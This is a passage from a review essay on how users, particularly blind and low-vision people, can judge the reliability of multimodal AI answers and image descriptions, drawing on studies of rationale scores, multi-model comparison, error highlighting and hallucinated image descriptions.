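The researchers scored rationales by LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and GPT-4o, which date from 2023 to early 2025. They used 500 questions from each of several collections, including A-OKVQA, which has multiple-choice questions that need some everyday knowledge, and VizWiz, the collection of questions from BLV people. Their main measure is

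discriminability = average score when the answer is right − average score when it is wrong

A useless score gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. These are the results on A-OKVQA:

| Score | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for the answer (best earlier score) | 0.106 | 0.247 | 0.098 |
| Visual Fidelity | 0.181 | 0.080 | 0.085 |
| Contrastiveness | 0.243 | 0.283 | 0.248 |
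| Product of the two | 0.320 | 0.315 | 0.266 |

The product of Visual Fidelity and Contrastiveness is the best of these measures, but Visual Fidelity, the check against the image, adds surprisingly little. For GPT-4o, it raised discriminability from 0.248 with Contrastiveness alone to 0.266. Contrastiveness can be computed without the image. Visual Fidelity helped most with LLaVA, the weakest model.

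The advantage was smaller over a wider range of questions. Averaged across the models and all three collections, including the college-level problems of MMMU-Pro, the product had a discriminability of 0.161, compared with 0.100 for the best earlier score.

An alternative that takes less computation is the probability the model assigns to its own answer, which He and colleagues could read directly from LLaVA. On A-OKVQA, its discriminability was 0.252, somewhat below the product's. But it was much better calibrated, meaning that answers with a confidence of 80%, for example, were right about 80% of the time. The usual measure of calibration groups answers by score, takes the gap in each group between the average score and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps. By this measure, LLaVA's own confidence was off by 0.046 on A-OKVQA and the product by 0.164, while on MMMU-Pro the model's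 confidence was off by 0.356 and the product by 0.144. Computing the product therefore seems worthwhile for hard questions, or when a closed model's probabilities are unavailable. None of the user experiments included the model's own confidence, so we don't know whether it would have helped people just as much.

The scores did worst on GPT-4o's answers to VizWiz questions. Visual Fidelity had a discriminability of 0.024, and several other scores had negative discriminability, meaning that rationales for wrong answers scored higher than those for right ones. The researchers attribute this mostly to the answer key. When GPT-4o was asked what was written on a screen, it answered "set up windows", which did appear there, but the key had "windows 7 home premium". It answered "downtown Toronto" for a city view because it recognised a bank's logo, but the key had "tall buildings" and similar phrases.

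An expert reviewed 20 answers per model that the answer key marked wrong despite a Visual Fidelity score above 0.9. Twelve of GPT-4o's answers were valid, as were five of Qwen's and three of LLaVA's. These marking errors explain a good part of the failure, but the other answers (eight from GPT-4o, 15 from Qwen and 17 from LLaVA) were wrong even though the verifier had confirmed almost everything in their rationales.

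Contrastiveness is also harder to apply to open questions, because it needs a list of options. For VizWiz, the researchers had GPT-4o invent three plausible wrong answers to each question. When they replaced A-OKVQA's original options with answers invented the same way, discriminability roughly halved, from 0.248 to 0.111 for GPT-4o. The prompt also included the correct answer. An app would not have that answer, so it would need another source of alternatives to use this version of the score on a real photograph.

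### What people did with the scores

In the main user study, participants saw a question, LLaVA's answer and its rationale, but not the image, and judged the answer "correct", "incorrect" or "unsure". They did not know that half of the 100 questions from each collection had wrong answers. Each condition had 30 participants with ten questions each, so three people judged every question. The participants were online workers in the United States with university degrees, and were not screened for vision. A timer made them wait long enough to read the rationale. They gained ten cents for a right judgement, lost ten for a wrong one and got nothing for "unsure".

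The table gives the results on A-OKVQA. Accuracy leaves out "unsure" responses. The shares of right answers accepted and the d′ values are calculated from the published rates, with "unsure" counted as not accepting.

| Shown with the rationale | Right answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.7% | 14.0% | 60.7% | 59.1% | 0.52 |
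| Random number | 69.3% | 18.0% | 50.7% | 59.9% | 0.49 |
| Visual Fidelity, number | 82.7% | 10.0% | 58.7% | 62.9% | 0.72 |
| Visual Fidelity, in words | 80.0% | 11.3% | 45.3% | 68.6% | 0.96 |
| Contrastiveness, number | 84.7% | 8.7% | 56.7% | 64.1% | 0.85 |
| Contrastiveness, in words | 78.0% | 16.0% | 56.7% | 61.3% | 0.60 |
| Both, as numbers | 81.3% | 11.3% | 48.7% | 66.4% | 0.92 |
| Both, in words | 78.7% | 14.0% | 46.0% | 67.2% | 0.90 |
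| Average of the two | 86.0% | 10.0% | 52.7% | 66.2% | 1.01 |
| Product of the two | 81.3% | 8.7% | 45.3% | 70.2% | 1.01 |

When people saw only the rationale, they accepted six in ten wrong answers. Adding the product raised accuracy by 11.1 percentage points, cut the share of wrong answers accepted by 15.4 points, and reduced under-reliance by 5.3 points. People also became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with d′ nearly doubling.

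People who saw a random number, which carried no information, accepted 10 points fewer wrong answers than people who saw no number. They also accepted 9 points fewer right answers, and d′ hardly changed. Showing any number at all could therefore account for perhaps two-thirds of the much-quoted drop in false belief. The main added effect of the product was that people kept accepting the right answers.

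Each acceptance rate in the table is based on 150 judgements, so a difference of less than about 11 points between two conditions could be due to chance. The product's effect on false belief is larger than that, but the random number's effect is slightly smaller. The ranking of the scores is much less certain. The product and the average have the same d′ here, but if the "unsure" responses are dropped instead, the product's d′ is higher, at about 1.3 compared with 1.0.

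Words worked better than numbers for Visual Fidelity. When participants read up to two details that the verifier had confirmed and up to two that it had not, instead of a percentage, the share of wrong answers they accepted fell by 13 percentage points. This makes sense because a reader judging an answer about the time of day can see that an unconfirmed shadow matters, unlike an unconfirmed hat. On VizWiz, accuracy was 59.4% with the rationale alone, 64.7% with the number and 69.1% with the words. For Contrastiveness, the words listed other options that the rationale also fitted, and people who saw this list rejected nearly twice as many right answers as those who saw the number.

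He and colleagues also showed the same numbers under different names. For instance, they described the product as confidence that the rationale describes the image accurately. Most results barely changed, and the researchers conclude that people respond to the number rather than its label. This is a risk for designers because users will apparently read a Visual Fidelity score of 95% as a 95% chance that the answer is right, even though the score is about supporting details.

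A supplementary study followed people as the information built up. They judged each answer alone, then with the rationale, then with a score as well. Pooling the seven versions that used A-OKVQA gives the following:

| Seen so far | Unsure | Right judgement | Wrong judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 71% | 17% | 12% |
| Answer and rationale | 24% | 46% | 30% |
| Answer, rationale and score | 7% | 58% | 35% |

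The rationale made people willing to decide. Among those who did, accuracy rose from 59% to 61%, then to 63% with the scores, so the main effect was to replace "unsure" with a verdict that was wrong about two times in five. He and colleagues view these figures more favorably, stressing that uncertainty fell while accuracy rose. Some of the early caution may be artificial, since participants knew that more was coming and could earn a bonus only at the last stage. Still, "unsure" is a reasonable response to an answer about a picture one can't see, and both the rationale and the score discouraged it. The payment scheme did too, because a guess paid off on average whenever it was more likely to be right than wrong, and someone asking about a pill bottle should want much better odds than that.

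This study did not include the product. The scores it did include helped less than in the main study, where people saw everything at once. With Visual Fidelity presented in words, accuracy was 62.3%, compared with 68.6% in the main study. People may be slow to change their minds once they have committed to a judgment after reading a rationale. If so, an app should show the score before the rationale or alongside it.

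### One MLLM checking another

The obvious objection is that the verifier is also an MLLM and may hallucinate the same details as the first model. When Saito and colleagues had GPT-4o check its own descriptions, it did only slightly better than chance.

He et al. ran three audits. In the first, three experts reviewed 210 verification questions from 100 rationales. They judged that 95.2% of the questions were properly based on the rationale and image, and that 95.0% of the verifier's answers were correct. These figures are good, but they combine true and false details. If most of the details were true, a verifier that always answered "yes" would also look accurate, and MLLMs tend to answer "yes". With only about two questions per rationale, one verifier mistake can also change a rationale's score by half its range.

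In the second audit, two experts judged 100 rationales themselves. Agreement is given as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On Visual Fidelity, the experts agreed with each other at 0.68 and with the automatic score at about 0.50. On Contrastiveness, they agreed with each other at only 0.46 and with the automatic score at 0.44 and 0.39. The automatic score therefore agreed with the experts on Contrastiveness nearly as well as they agreed with each other, but people don't judge this quality very consistently.

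For the third audit, the researchers replaced GPT-4o as the verifier with smaller open models. Average discriminability was 0.109 with GPT-4o, 0.061 with Gemma-3n-E4B and 0.154 with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On GPT-4o's own A-OKVQA rationales, discriminability was 0.156 with Qwen's checks and 0.085 with GPT-4o's. Qwen's checks also beat GPT-4o's on Qwen's own rationales, so a bias toward a model's own output doesn't seem to explain the difference. The method doesn't depend on one particular verifier, and a developer would be wise to try several.

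Research on MLLMs as judges gives more reason for worry. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) had models choose the better of two answers about an image and compared the choices with people's. Removing the image lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by only one point on one test set and three on another. The judges mostly picked the more informative answer, and the main models tested were 41 to 59 points less accurate when that answer was wrong than when it was right. For a question about the name of a park, the judge preferred an answer that gave a name, supposedly inscribed on a bench, to one that correctly said the image did not show the name. A judge like that could easily accept a rationale because it is detailed.

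Newer models also miss many errors. Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, planted errors in good answers about images and had four models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, grade the answers before and after. Depending on the model and the instructions, 25% to 48% of the errors left the grade unchanged. Even a changed grade was poor evidence that the model had detected the error, because grades also changed after harmless edits. In one setup, the grade stayed the same for 28.2% of real errors and 28.4% of harmless edits. Errors about visible objects, attributes and positions, which Visual Fidelity has to check, were among the hardest to catch.

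Both of these tests, however, asked for a verdict on whole answers, while the Visual Fidelity verifier gets one narrow question at a time. This difference probably matters a great deal. When Zou and colleagues put the park question directly to the same model that had chosen the invented name, it correctly replied that the name could not be determined. They therefore have the judge first correct the candidate answers against the image and then compare the originals with the corrected text, which improved accuracy by up to 9.8%. Khan and colleagues also found that judges sometimes described an error in their written comments without lowering the grade, so showing users only the grade would leave out that information.

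The user study used GPT-4o to check LLaVA, a much weaker model. On the full set of A-OKVQA questions, GPT-4o was right 91% of the time and LLaVA 70%. A developer who can use GPT-4o as a verifier could simply have it answer the question, and a user who accepted all its answers would do far better than the participants did with LLaVA's answers and the best score. Checking makes practical sense when the verifier is no stronger than the model it checks. This is the hardest case, and there are discriminability figures for it but no experiments with people.

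### From half wrong to mostly right

Few people would use an assistant that was wrong half the time. Suppose instead that 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong and people accept right and wrong answers at the rates in the study. They would accept 708 right answers and 61 wrong ones with rationales alone, and 732 right answers and 45 wrong ones with the product. The share of accepted answers that are wrong would fall from 7.9% to 5.8%, a real improvement but less striking than 15.4 points.

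The balanced set may also have favoured the product over the other scores. The product multiplies two numbers below 1, so it tends to be low, which suits a model that is often wrong. On the study's 100 A-OKVQA questions, its calibration error was 0.133, against 0.227 for the average of the two scores. On the full 500 questions, where LLaVA was right 70% of the time, the average had the lower error, at 0.109 against 0.164 for the product. For GPT-4o, the average's error was 0.090 and the product's was 0.233. In further experiments with the label held constant, He and colleagues found that calibration error accounted for about 60% of the differences in users' accuracy between scores. So although the product made people usefully suspicious of LLaVA, it could make them distrust a better model too much unless the developer first adjusts the scores to that model's actual error rate.

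## The case for showing disagreement, marked errors and alternatives instead of reasons

Users can't tell from a single score for a whole answer which word to doubt. If an app gives its description of a medicine bottle a score of 60%, the user can only trust all of it a little less, from the brand name to the dose. The user would know to ask a pharmacist about the dose if the app reported that two models read it as 8 mg and a third as 6 mg.

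Some researchers would therefore leave out the model's reasons, because they think users need to know which words are doubtful and what else might be true. A rationale supports its claim even when the claim is false, whereas an alternative gives users a competing description. Alternatives also show how much the doubt matters. Few people would act differently if a chair were magenta rather than red, but anyone would want to know that their shampoo might be a cleaning product. Users can understand that two descriptions conflict without seeing the picture. People do react to conflicts. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants agreed less often with wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves.

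Disagreement between models is evidence about the models and only indirectly about the image, which is the weakness of this position. It helps users tell true claims from false ones only if models disagree more about false claims than about true ones. Models can disagree about a correct claim, and they can all make the same mistake.

### Comparing nine descriptions

Some blind and low-vision (BLV) people already check descriptions by running a photograph through several apps. This takes time, and because a screen reader reads text aloud in sequence, they have to remember the first description while listening to the second. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) presents a prototype that compares the descriptions for them.

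The user uploads an image and a question. The prototype sends both to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, three times each, and collects nine descriptions. Repeating the query shows the randomness within one model, while using several models shows differences that come from training. The prototype keeps the wording fixed by default, but users can have the question paraphrased, which sometimes changes the answer. When asked whether some clothes matched, Gemini said not really, but when asked whether they went well together, it called them "a fairly standard casual combination".

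Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then splits the descriptions into atomic facts, which are much the same as claims, and groups those about the same thing. "A person is wearing a red shirt" and "the individual has on a crimson top" count as one fact in different words. "The shirt is red" and "the shirt is orange" count as a disagreement. Users can read the results in three forms:

- **A list** of the nine original descriptions in a table.
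- **A variation-aware description**, which is a single text that joins the alternatives with "or", as in "a white coffee table with a marble or glass or wood top".
- **A variation summary**, which sorts the facts into agreements, disagreements and details that only some descriptions mention. For one photograph of a living room, it reported that Claude described the main piece of furniture as a bed and Gemini described it as an armchair or couch.

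The grouping can also introduce errors. If Gemini 2.5 Pro treated "navy" and "black" as the same colour, a user choosing socks would not learn that the models had disagreed.

Fifteen BLV people tested the prototype on nine images, six from VizWiz and three from Reddit. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose difficult images. Some were maps and charts, which MLLMs often misread, some were poor photographs, and some came with questions of taste, such as whether a room's decoration worked. Each participant had a single description for three images, the list for three, and the variation-aware description with the summary for three. They had up to four minutes per image to name any claims that were incorrect, that the image could not confirm, or that were only opinions. The researchers then compared the reported claims with the images.

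The table gives the totals for each condition, from 45 readings (15 people with three images each).

| Reported as unreliable | Single description | List of nine | Variation-aware description and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that were incorrect | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Claims that the image could not confirm | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| Sound claims, reported by mistake | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Opinions | 1 | 12 | 13 |
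| Irrelevant comments | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| All reports | 24 | 101 | 118 |
| Average rating of reliability (1 to 7) | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

The paper's headline result is a 4.9-fold rise in unreliable claims identified, from 24 reports to 118, but these counts include mistaken reports. Reports of claims that really were incorrect rose ninefold, from 7 to 63, while mistaken reports rose more slowly, from 5 to 13. Of the reports that the researchers could judge right or wrong, 78% were right with a single description and 88% with the aligned version. People who had merely become suspicious of everything would probably have reported many more sound claims, so this is decent evidence that people were telling true claims from false ones.

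We cannot calculate d′, however, because nobody counted how many correct claims the participants read and did not report. Nine descriptions also contain more errors than one. If only Claude mistakes an armchair for a bed, a participant who sees only GPT-4o's description cannot report that error. Some of the ninefold rise must therefore come from having more errors to find, and finding an error in a description one would never have read helps little. A fairer test would ask everyone about the claims in the same description, with and without the other eight for comparison.

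Participants based 112 of the 118 reports in the aligned condition on inconsistencies, which sometimes led them to doubt correct claims. One person reported a correct mention of Romania on a map because only some of the models had included it. The other models had described different details. An omission is much weaker evidence against a claim than a contradiction, and a display should clearly distinguish the two.

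But a detail that appears in only one model's output can also reveal an omission in the others, which none of the detectors described earlier can do. A participant who often posts photographs online learned from one model that a dragonfly was out of focus. He thought he would have missed this with ChatGPT alone.

The ratings of reliability are harder to interpret than the reports. Before the test, participants rated MLLM descriptions in general at 4.56 out of 7. They then rated single descriptions of these unusually difficult images at 5.78, which was surely too high, and the aligned versions at 3.93. Lower trust was probably right for these images. But the study had no easy images with reliable descriptions, so we can't tell from the ratings alone whether trust would have stayed high where it was deserved.

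Fourteen of the 15 participants preferred some form of comparison to a single description, and 11 ranked the summary first. Most found the list too long to keep in mind. The summary and variation-aware description led to more reports per image than the list (2.62 against 2.24), but the difference could be due to chance, so their main advantage may be that people are willing to use them. Participants also tried the prototype on 18 images of their own, 14 of which involved matters with serious consequences, such as a health question or the path of a tornado.

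### Wording doubt for someone who cannot look

A BLV user with a single description has to judge it mostly by how it is written. Of the 24 reports in that condition, 13 cited missing detail and five cited hesitant language. One participant became suspicious because a description said an object "appears to be" a baseball card. Another thought a description of a chart about Taylor Swift's albums was very reliable because it had no "perhaps" or "there may be", although it was among the descriptions with the most factual errors. Hedges therefore influence trust, but they don't reliably appear where the model is wrong.

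*Barriers and Opportunities to Accessible Social Media Content Authoring* (2021) cites earlier findings that the phrasing of automatic captions affects how sceptical blind readers are, and that these readers may rely more on a caption than on their own intuition. One older remedy, which Chen and colleagues attribute to MacLeod and colleagues, is to state the model's confidence in the caption, either in words ("there's a small chance I could be wrong") or as a number ("there's a 20% chance I could be wrong"). This works poorly for the long descriptions that MLLMs write, because a single hedge covers both correct and incorrect claims. For example, a model can correctly identify a bar chart but get the highest price on it wrong. Many closed models also don't give developers the probabilities needed for such a hedge.

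The prototype uses the nine descriptions to measure support for each variation. Users can hear this support as a percentage, in words, or by source. For the coffee table, the marble top is "56%", "moderately supported", or "3 of 3 GPT, 2 of 3 Gemini". Five participants liked the named sources best, four preferred percentages, four wanted no indicator, and only two chose words. Others found the words ambiguous or confusing, and the researchers' own example uses them inconsistently. A third of the descriptions mention the glass top and a third mention some books in the same room, but the glass top is "poorly supported" while the books are "moderately supported".

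The figure of 56% means that five of the nine descriptions mention marble, not that there is a 56% chance that the top is marble. Users could easily confuse the two, since participants in the experiments by He and colleagues responded to a number in much the same way whatever its label.

Naming the sources avoids this problem. It also shows the user that GPT and Gemini disagree with Claude, and that Claude's three descriptions all mention a glass top, a repetition that adds little evidence. But a screen reader user has to listen to the names every time. "GPT and Gemini describe the top as marble, Claude as glass" would be a reasonable compromise, though the study recorded only which indicators people liked, not which helped them find errors.

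### Errors that every model makes

Users are most likely to trust the summary's list of agreements. One participant said she felt "pretty secure" about it. Whether that trust is justified depends on how often models make the same mistake.

Suppose three models describe the same 1,000 details and each is wrong about 100 of them. If their errors were independent, all three would be wrong about only one detail. Now suppose all three share 50 errors, and each makes another 50 that the others don't. The models then disagree about 150 details and agree about 850, and 50 of those 850 are false. A user who trusts every agreement still believes half of any one model's errors, and with more confidence than before.

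All the research below used text only. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports substantial agreement between models even when both are wrong. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture agreed on their errors more often, and so did more accurate models. One model that accepts images chose the same wrong answer as a closely related text-only model 97% of the time. Choosing the three MLLMs from different developers, as Chen and colleagues did, is therefore sensible, but it doesn't make their errors independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The paper puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3.

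*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 was right. This is more encouraging for showing disagreement than for voting, because a single dissenting model is enough to warn the user. But with 15 models, at least one would also disagree with many correct claims, and the user would be back to doubting nearly everything.

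With fewer models, more errors go unnoticed. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four models whether 300 writing systems had certain features, and all four gave the same wrong answer on 172 of 3,000 items, or 5.7%. These were yes-or-no questions, so models that were all wrong had to agree, whereas open descriptions leave more room for different mistakes.

Images add a source of shared error that these tests lack, because every model receives the same photograph. If glare covers part of an 8, all nine descriptions may give it as a 6. A fourth model wouldn't help much, but another photograph from a different angle might, and some BLV users already try this. Chen and colleagues list varying the image as an option for future systems, but their prototype varies only the models, the prompts and the number of attempts.

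### Marking doubtful words and offering replacements

A different approach is to mark the suspect words in a single text and suggest replacements. Zhao, Nguyen and Daumé (2024), in *Successfully Guiding Humans with Imperfect Instructions by Highlighting Potential Errors*, tried this with directions for walking through a house. A small language model wrote the directions from photographs along a route. In a sample of 40, about two-thirds contained a hallucination, and 20.9% of the phrases about objects and directions were false. A typical error is "turn left" where the route turns right.

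Their system, HEAR, has two small classifiers, each of which receives the directions and the photographs. The first estimates whether a phrase is false. It learned from directions written by people, into which the researchers had inserted errors. The second estimates whether a false phrase needs replacing or should be deleted because nothing on the route corresponds to it. HEAR then ranks the possible corrections:

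score for a replacement = P(the phrase needs replacing) × P(the replacement is right)

score for deletion = P(the phrase needs deleting)

(The paper prints the last factor of the first formula as the probability that the replacement is itself a hallucination. That would put the worst replacements first, so it is presumably a slip.)

Suppose HEAR has flagged "turn right" and estimates a 0.8 chance that it needs replacing. If "turn left" has a 0.7 chance of being correct and "go straight" has a 0.4 chance, their scores are 0.56 and 0.32, and deletion scores 0.2. HEAR highlights up to three phrases, and the user can click on one to see its three highest-scoring corrections. It doesn't display the probabilities, because they may be inaccurate and people interpret them differently.

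HEAR was far from perfect. Its F1 on the test routes, averaged over false and correct phrases, was 66.5 out of 100, compared with 43.8 for random guessing. Its top three suggestions included the right correction 70.6% of the time. Three random suggestions would have included it 50.4% of the time, probably because a typical direction has only about six alternatives.

Eighty people recruited online then followed the directions through simulated homes. The researchers analysed 90 attempts with each version of the system. Everyone knew that the directions might be wrong, so the first row of the table already includes the effect of a general warning.

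| Help given | Reached the goal | Average distance from the goal | Times people checked their position |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warning only | 68.9% | 6.6 m | 2.9 |
| HEAR's highlights | 75.6% | 4.7 m | 3.4 |
| HEAR's highlights and suggestions | 77.8% | 4.6 m | 4.1 |
| Researchers' highlights | 81.1% | 3.4 m | 3.5 |
| Researchers' highlights and corrections | 87.8% | 2.7 m | 3.6 |

Zhao and colleagues report that HEAR raised the success rate by 13%, a relative increase from 62 successes in 90 attempts to 70. Only the versions with the researchers' own highlights were statistically better than the warning, so HEAR's gain could be due to chance. The evidence that accurate highlights and corrections help is stronger.

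Unlike most readers of image descriptions, the participants could also press a button to learn whether they had reached the goal, and try another way if they hadn't. People with suggestions pressed it more often, and the researchers think having definite possibilities to explore kept them from giving up. A list of alternatives is very useful to someone who can test them, as readers of image descriptions sometimes can. One participant in the study of BLV users pointed out that if models disagreed about whether a bottle was square or round, he could settle it by holding the bottle. Holding it would not help him settle a disagreement about the dose.

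The highlights seem to have done more than lower trust, since a general loss of trust would not have brought people closer to the goal. Participants with HEAR were also more confident that they had followed the right path (4.2 out of 5, compared with 3.8 with the warning alone). But the researchers recorded where people ended up and not which phrases they believed, so extra attempts may explain part of the improvement, and there are no separate figures for true and false phrases.

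A wrong correction can make a false alarm more convincing, much as a rationale can. In one case, HEAR wrongly highlighted the instruction to leave by "the door on the right", and its top suggestion was to delete the phrase. One person who saw only the highlight still reached the goal, while another who also saw the suggestions went the other way. The researchers think the two errors seemed to confirm each other. HEAR's suggestions come from the same small pair of classifiers as its highlights, so they are hardly independent evidence, but a user has no way to know that.

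Marking correct words as errors is also risky. In another case, the directions told the user to stop in front of the television instead of the bed. HEAR highlighted "in front of" rather than "television", and the user ended up in the wrong place. In a third case, though, HEAR correctly highlighted "turn right" but offered no correct replacement, and the user still worked out that the way was straight ahead.

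### Better judgement or just less trust

Three studies of written text show more clearly how warnings and marks affect trust in true and false statements. None involved images, and in two of them participants had no outside source to consult while judging.

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, tested a general warning. For each of 54 questions, GPT-3.5 wrote a correct answer, one with minor invention and one with major invention. For example, its answers about the colour of the sun from space were white, "a pale violet hue", and neon green, supposedly a closely guarded secret of space agencies. The 419 participants each rated the accuracy of 18 answers from 1 to 5. About half saw a notice with every answer that the responses might contain inaccurate information.

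The warning lowered the average rating of minor hallucinations from 3.29 to 3.13 and of major ones from 2.56 to 2.30, while correct answers stayed almost the same, at 3.98 without the warning and 4.00 with it. This is a small but statistically clear improvement in how well the ratings separated hallucinations from correct answers. General suspicion should have lowered the ratings of correct answers too, and there was plenty of room for them to fall, since people recognised only 72% of correct answers as correct. With the warning, people detected 32% of minor hallucinations, up from 25%, and 57% of major ones, up from 48%. Assuming that acceptance of correct answers didn't change, each increase corresponds to a rise in d′ of about 0.2.

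The result shows that general warnings can do more than shift response bias. This is probably because the warning prompted people to use what they already knew, and most adults know that the sun isn't neon green. Nahar and colleagues suggest that their fairly educated participants may have been better at this than the general population. A BLV user who hears that a shirt is red may have no prior knowledge to check that against, so the same warning could well affect them differently.

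Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, compared a plain "Made with AI" banner with a panel showing how many of a text's claims had been verified, such as "5/5". Their 81 participants each read three short texts, about silk, matcha and quantum computing, and rated them from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). One text had the banner, one had the panel, and one had no mark. Some of the texts were true, and some contained inventions such as a "Hua Dynasty".

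| Shown with the text | True texts | False texts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.78 | 6.28 | −0.50 |
| "Made with AI" label | 6.70 | 5.04 | 1.66 |
| Panel of verified claims | 8.08 | 3.93 | 4.15 |

The panel raised the ratings of true texts and lowered those of false ones, producing a large gap between them. But the researchers had made the panel correct every time, with high values for every true text and none for the false ones. The experiment therefore shows that people will use a correct signal, but doesn't test how they respond to a wrong one. Judging by the evidence from wrong explanations, a wrong signal would probably mislead them.

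The label's result looks odd because the same banner appeared on true and false texts, so it gave no clue about which was which. It may have prompted people to read more carefully, as the warning did. The result may also reflect a difference in topics. The false text with a label was always about quantum computing, while the true ones were about matcha and silk. With no mark, the true text was always the one about quantum computing. The differences in the table therefore combine the effect of the interface with differences in how believable the topics were. Zhang and colleagues describe the label as lowering ratings of AI-written text indiscriminately, but their averages show higher ratings for true texts with the label than without it. The study can't establish that the label shifted ratings in general or that it improved judgement.

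A working version of the panel would need a score that is usually right. The researchers propose one that combines evidence from web searches with the agreement among five answers to the same question:

score = (share of answer pairs that do not contradict each other) × tanh( ⅕ Σ (evidence for a claim)^1.2 )

The sum is over the claims in the text, and tanh rises toward 1 as the total evidence grows. Five answers make ten pairs, so if one answer contradicts the other four, four pairs conflict and the first factor is 0.6. If all five answers contain the same false claim, the first factor is 1 and the score does not reveal the error. The researchers acknowledge this limit, which also applies to a display of disagreements.

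The second factor is also poorly suited to exposing a single false claim. Suppose a text has ten true claims and a search finds one perfectly matching, reputable page for each. The sum is 10, which gives a score of tanh(2), or about 0.96. An invented eleventh claim with no evidence adds nothing to the sum, so the score stays at 0.96. A panel with a count such as "10/11" would at least show the reader that evidence for one claim was missing.

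On 200 real answers, 41 of which GPT-4o judged false, the score's AUC was 0.54, barely above chance. Agreement among the answers alone did slightly better, at 0.60. Search evidence scored 0.47, partly because many pages also support popular misconceptions. The large separation in the table is therefore a result for an ideal signal, and the real signal is much weaker.

In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a signal that works. They gave 26 creative professionals, including filmmakers and journalists, a writing assistant that quotes from 162 documents about climate storytelling. In one version, a program compared each quotation with its source and underlined it in green for a strong match, yellow for a partial match or red for a weak one. A click opened the document at the right place. The other version had only numbered links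 to the documents. Everyone used each version for 20 minutes.

With the underlines, average trust rose from 4.58 to 5.11 out of 7. People moved the pointer over citations about 21 times instead of three or four, but this comparison is unfair because quotations in the plain version didn't respond to the pointer. The comparison between colours is more informative. Among the 18 people who used both the underlines and the numbered links, a doubtful quotation got 3.2 visits on average and a well-matched one 0.9. The colours evidently drew attention to the right places, since 79 of the 84 yellow or red quotations were wrong, usually because the assistant had invented them or attributed them to the wrong source.

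Xu and colleagues didn't measure whether people rejected the wrong quotations, and the number of documents people opened didn't rise by more than chance could explain. The data show a difference in where people looked and a general rise in trust. That rise may be justified, because 94% of the warnings were right. But the researchers checked none of the green quotations by hand, and a quotation can match its source perfectly and still be out of date. One participant complained that some of the sources were outdated.

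These warnings are accurate because the check only has to find the same words in a known document. An app could run a similar check on an image description that quotes a printed letter, if the user also had the letter as text. A photograph of a room has no written original to search, so the app has to depend on another model's reading of the picture.

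## Whether explanations report what is in the image

An explanation, like a second model's reading of a photograph, can help a user only if it contains information that the original error did not corrupt. The four positions disagree first about how often explanations from MLLMs contain such information.

Suppose a user sends a photograph of a mug and asks whether the coffee is hot. The model answers yes, "because steam is rising from the mug". If there is steam, but the model would have answered yes without it because text about coffee so often calls it hot, the explanation is true of the image but not faithful to how the model reached its answer. If there is no steam, and the model mistook a pale fold in a curtain for steam and based its answer on that, the explanation is faithful even though it is false of the image.

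Someone who only wants to know about this mug needs a rationale that is true of the image. Whether the rationale is also faithful to how the model reached its answer matters when the user asks about other mugs, because a model that ignores steam will also call cold coffee hot, and its rationale may well mention steam again.

In the curtain example, the rationale adds nothing because it comes from the same misreading as the answer. A box around the supposed steam would help a sighted user, who could see that the pixels inside it show a curtain. Whether a rationale can help also depends on where the error arose. If the connector lost a detail, the rationale cannot restore it. But Veikherman and colleagues estimated that in most of the errors they studied, evidence for the right answer had reached the language model. A rationale could bring out that evidence if the model draws on the image again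 while writing it.

### Descriptions of pictures that nobody sent

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, tested the extreme case, in which the model receives no image. They wrote 200 questions that refer to an image, ten in each of 20 categories such as chest X-rays, birds and newspapers, and sent only the text to GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and several variants. The models should have said that no image had arrived, but on average they described visual details without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time. When the researchers added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, the rate was 90% to 100% for most models.

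The invented details were very specific. Gemini-3-Pro gave a Texas licence plate as "BYR 3342" and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and mentioned its filtering structures, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle and mentioned its branching fibres. The researchers also asked Gemini-3-Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of several kinds of missing medical image, using a prompt that falsely stated that one image was attached. The model reported diseases far more often than normal findings, and many of those diseases, such as heart attacks and melanoma, would need urgent treatment.

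The 60% figure may be a little high. GPT-5 scored the answers, and it counted any answer that neither acknowledged the missing image nor expressed uncertainty as a mirage. The researchers also used developer interfaces. Models noticed the missing image more often in the ordinary chat apps, although adding "Number of attachments: 1" largely removed this advantage. In everyday use, the same situation arises when a photograph fails to upload, which a sighted user would probably notice but a BLV user might not.

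Asadi and colleagues also gave four models the questions from six standard tests of visual understanding, with and without the images, and calculated

mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images

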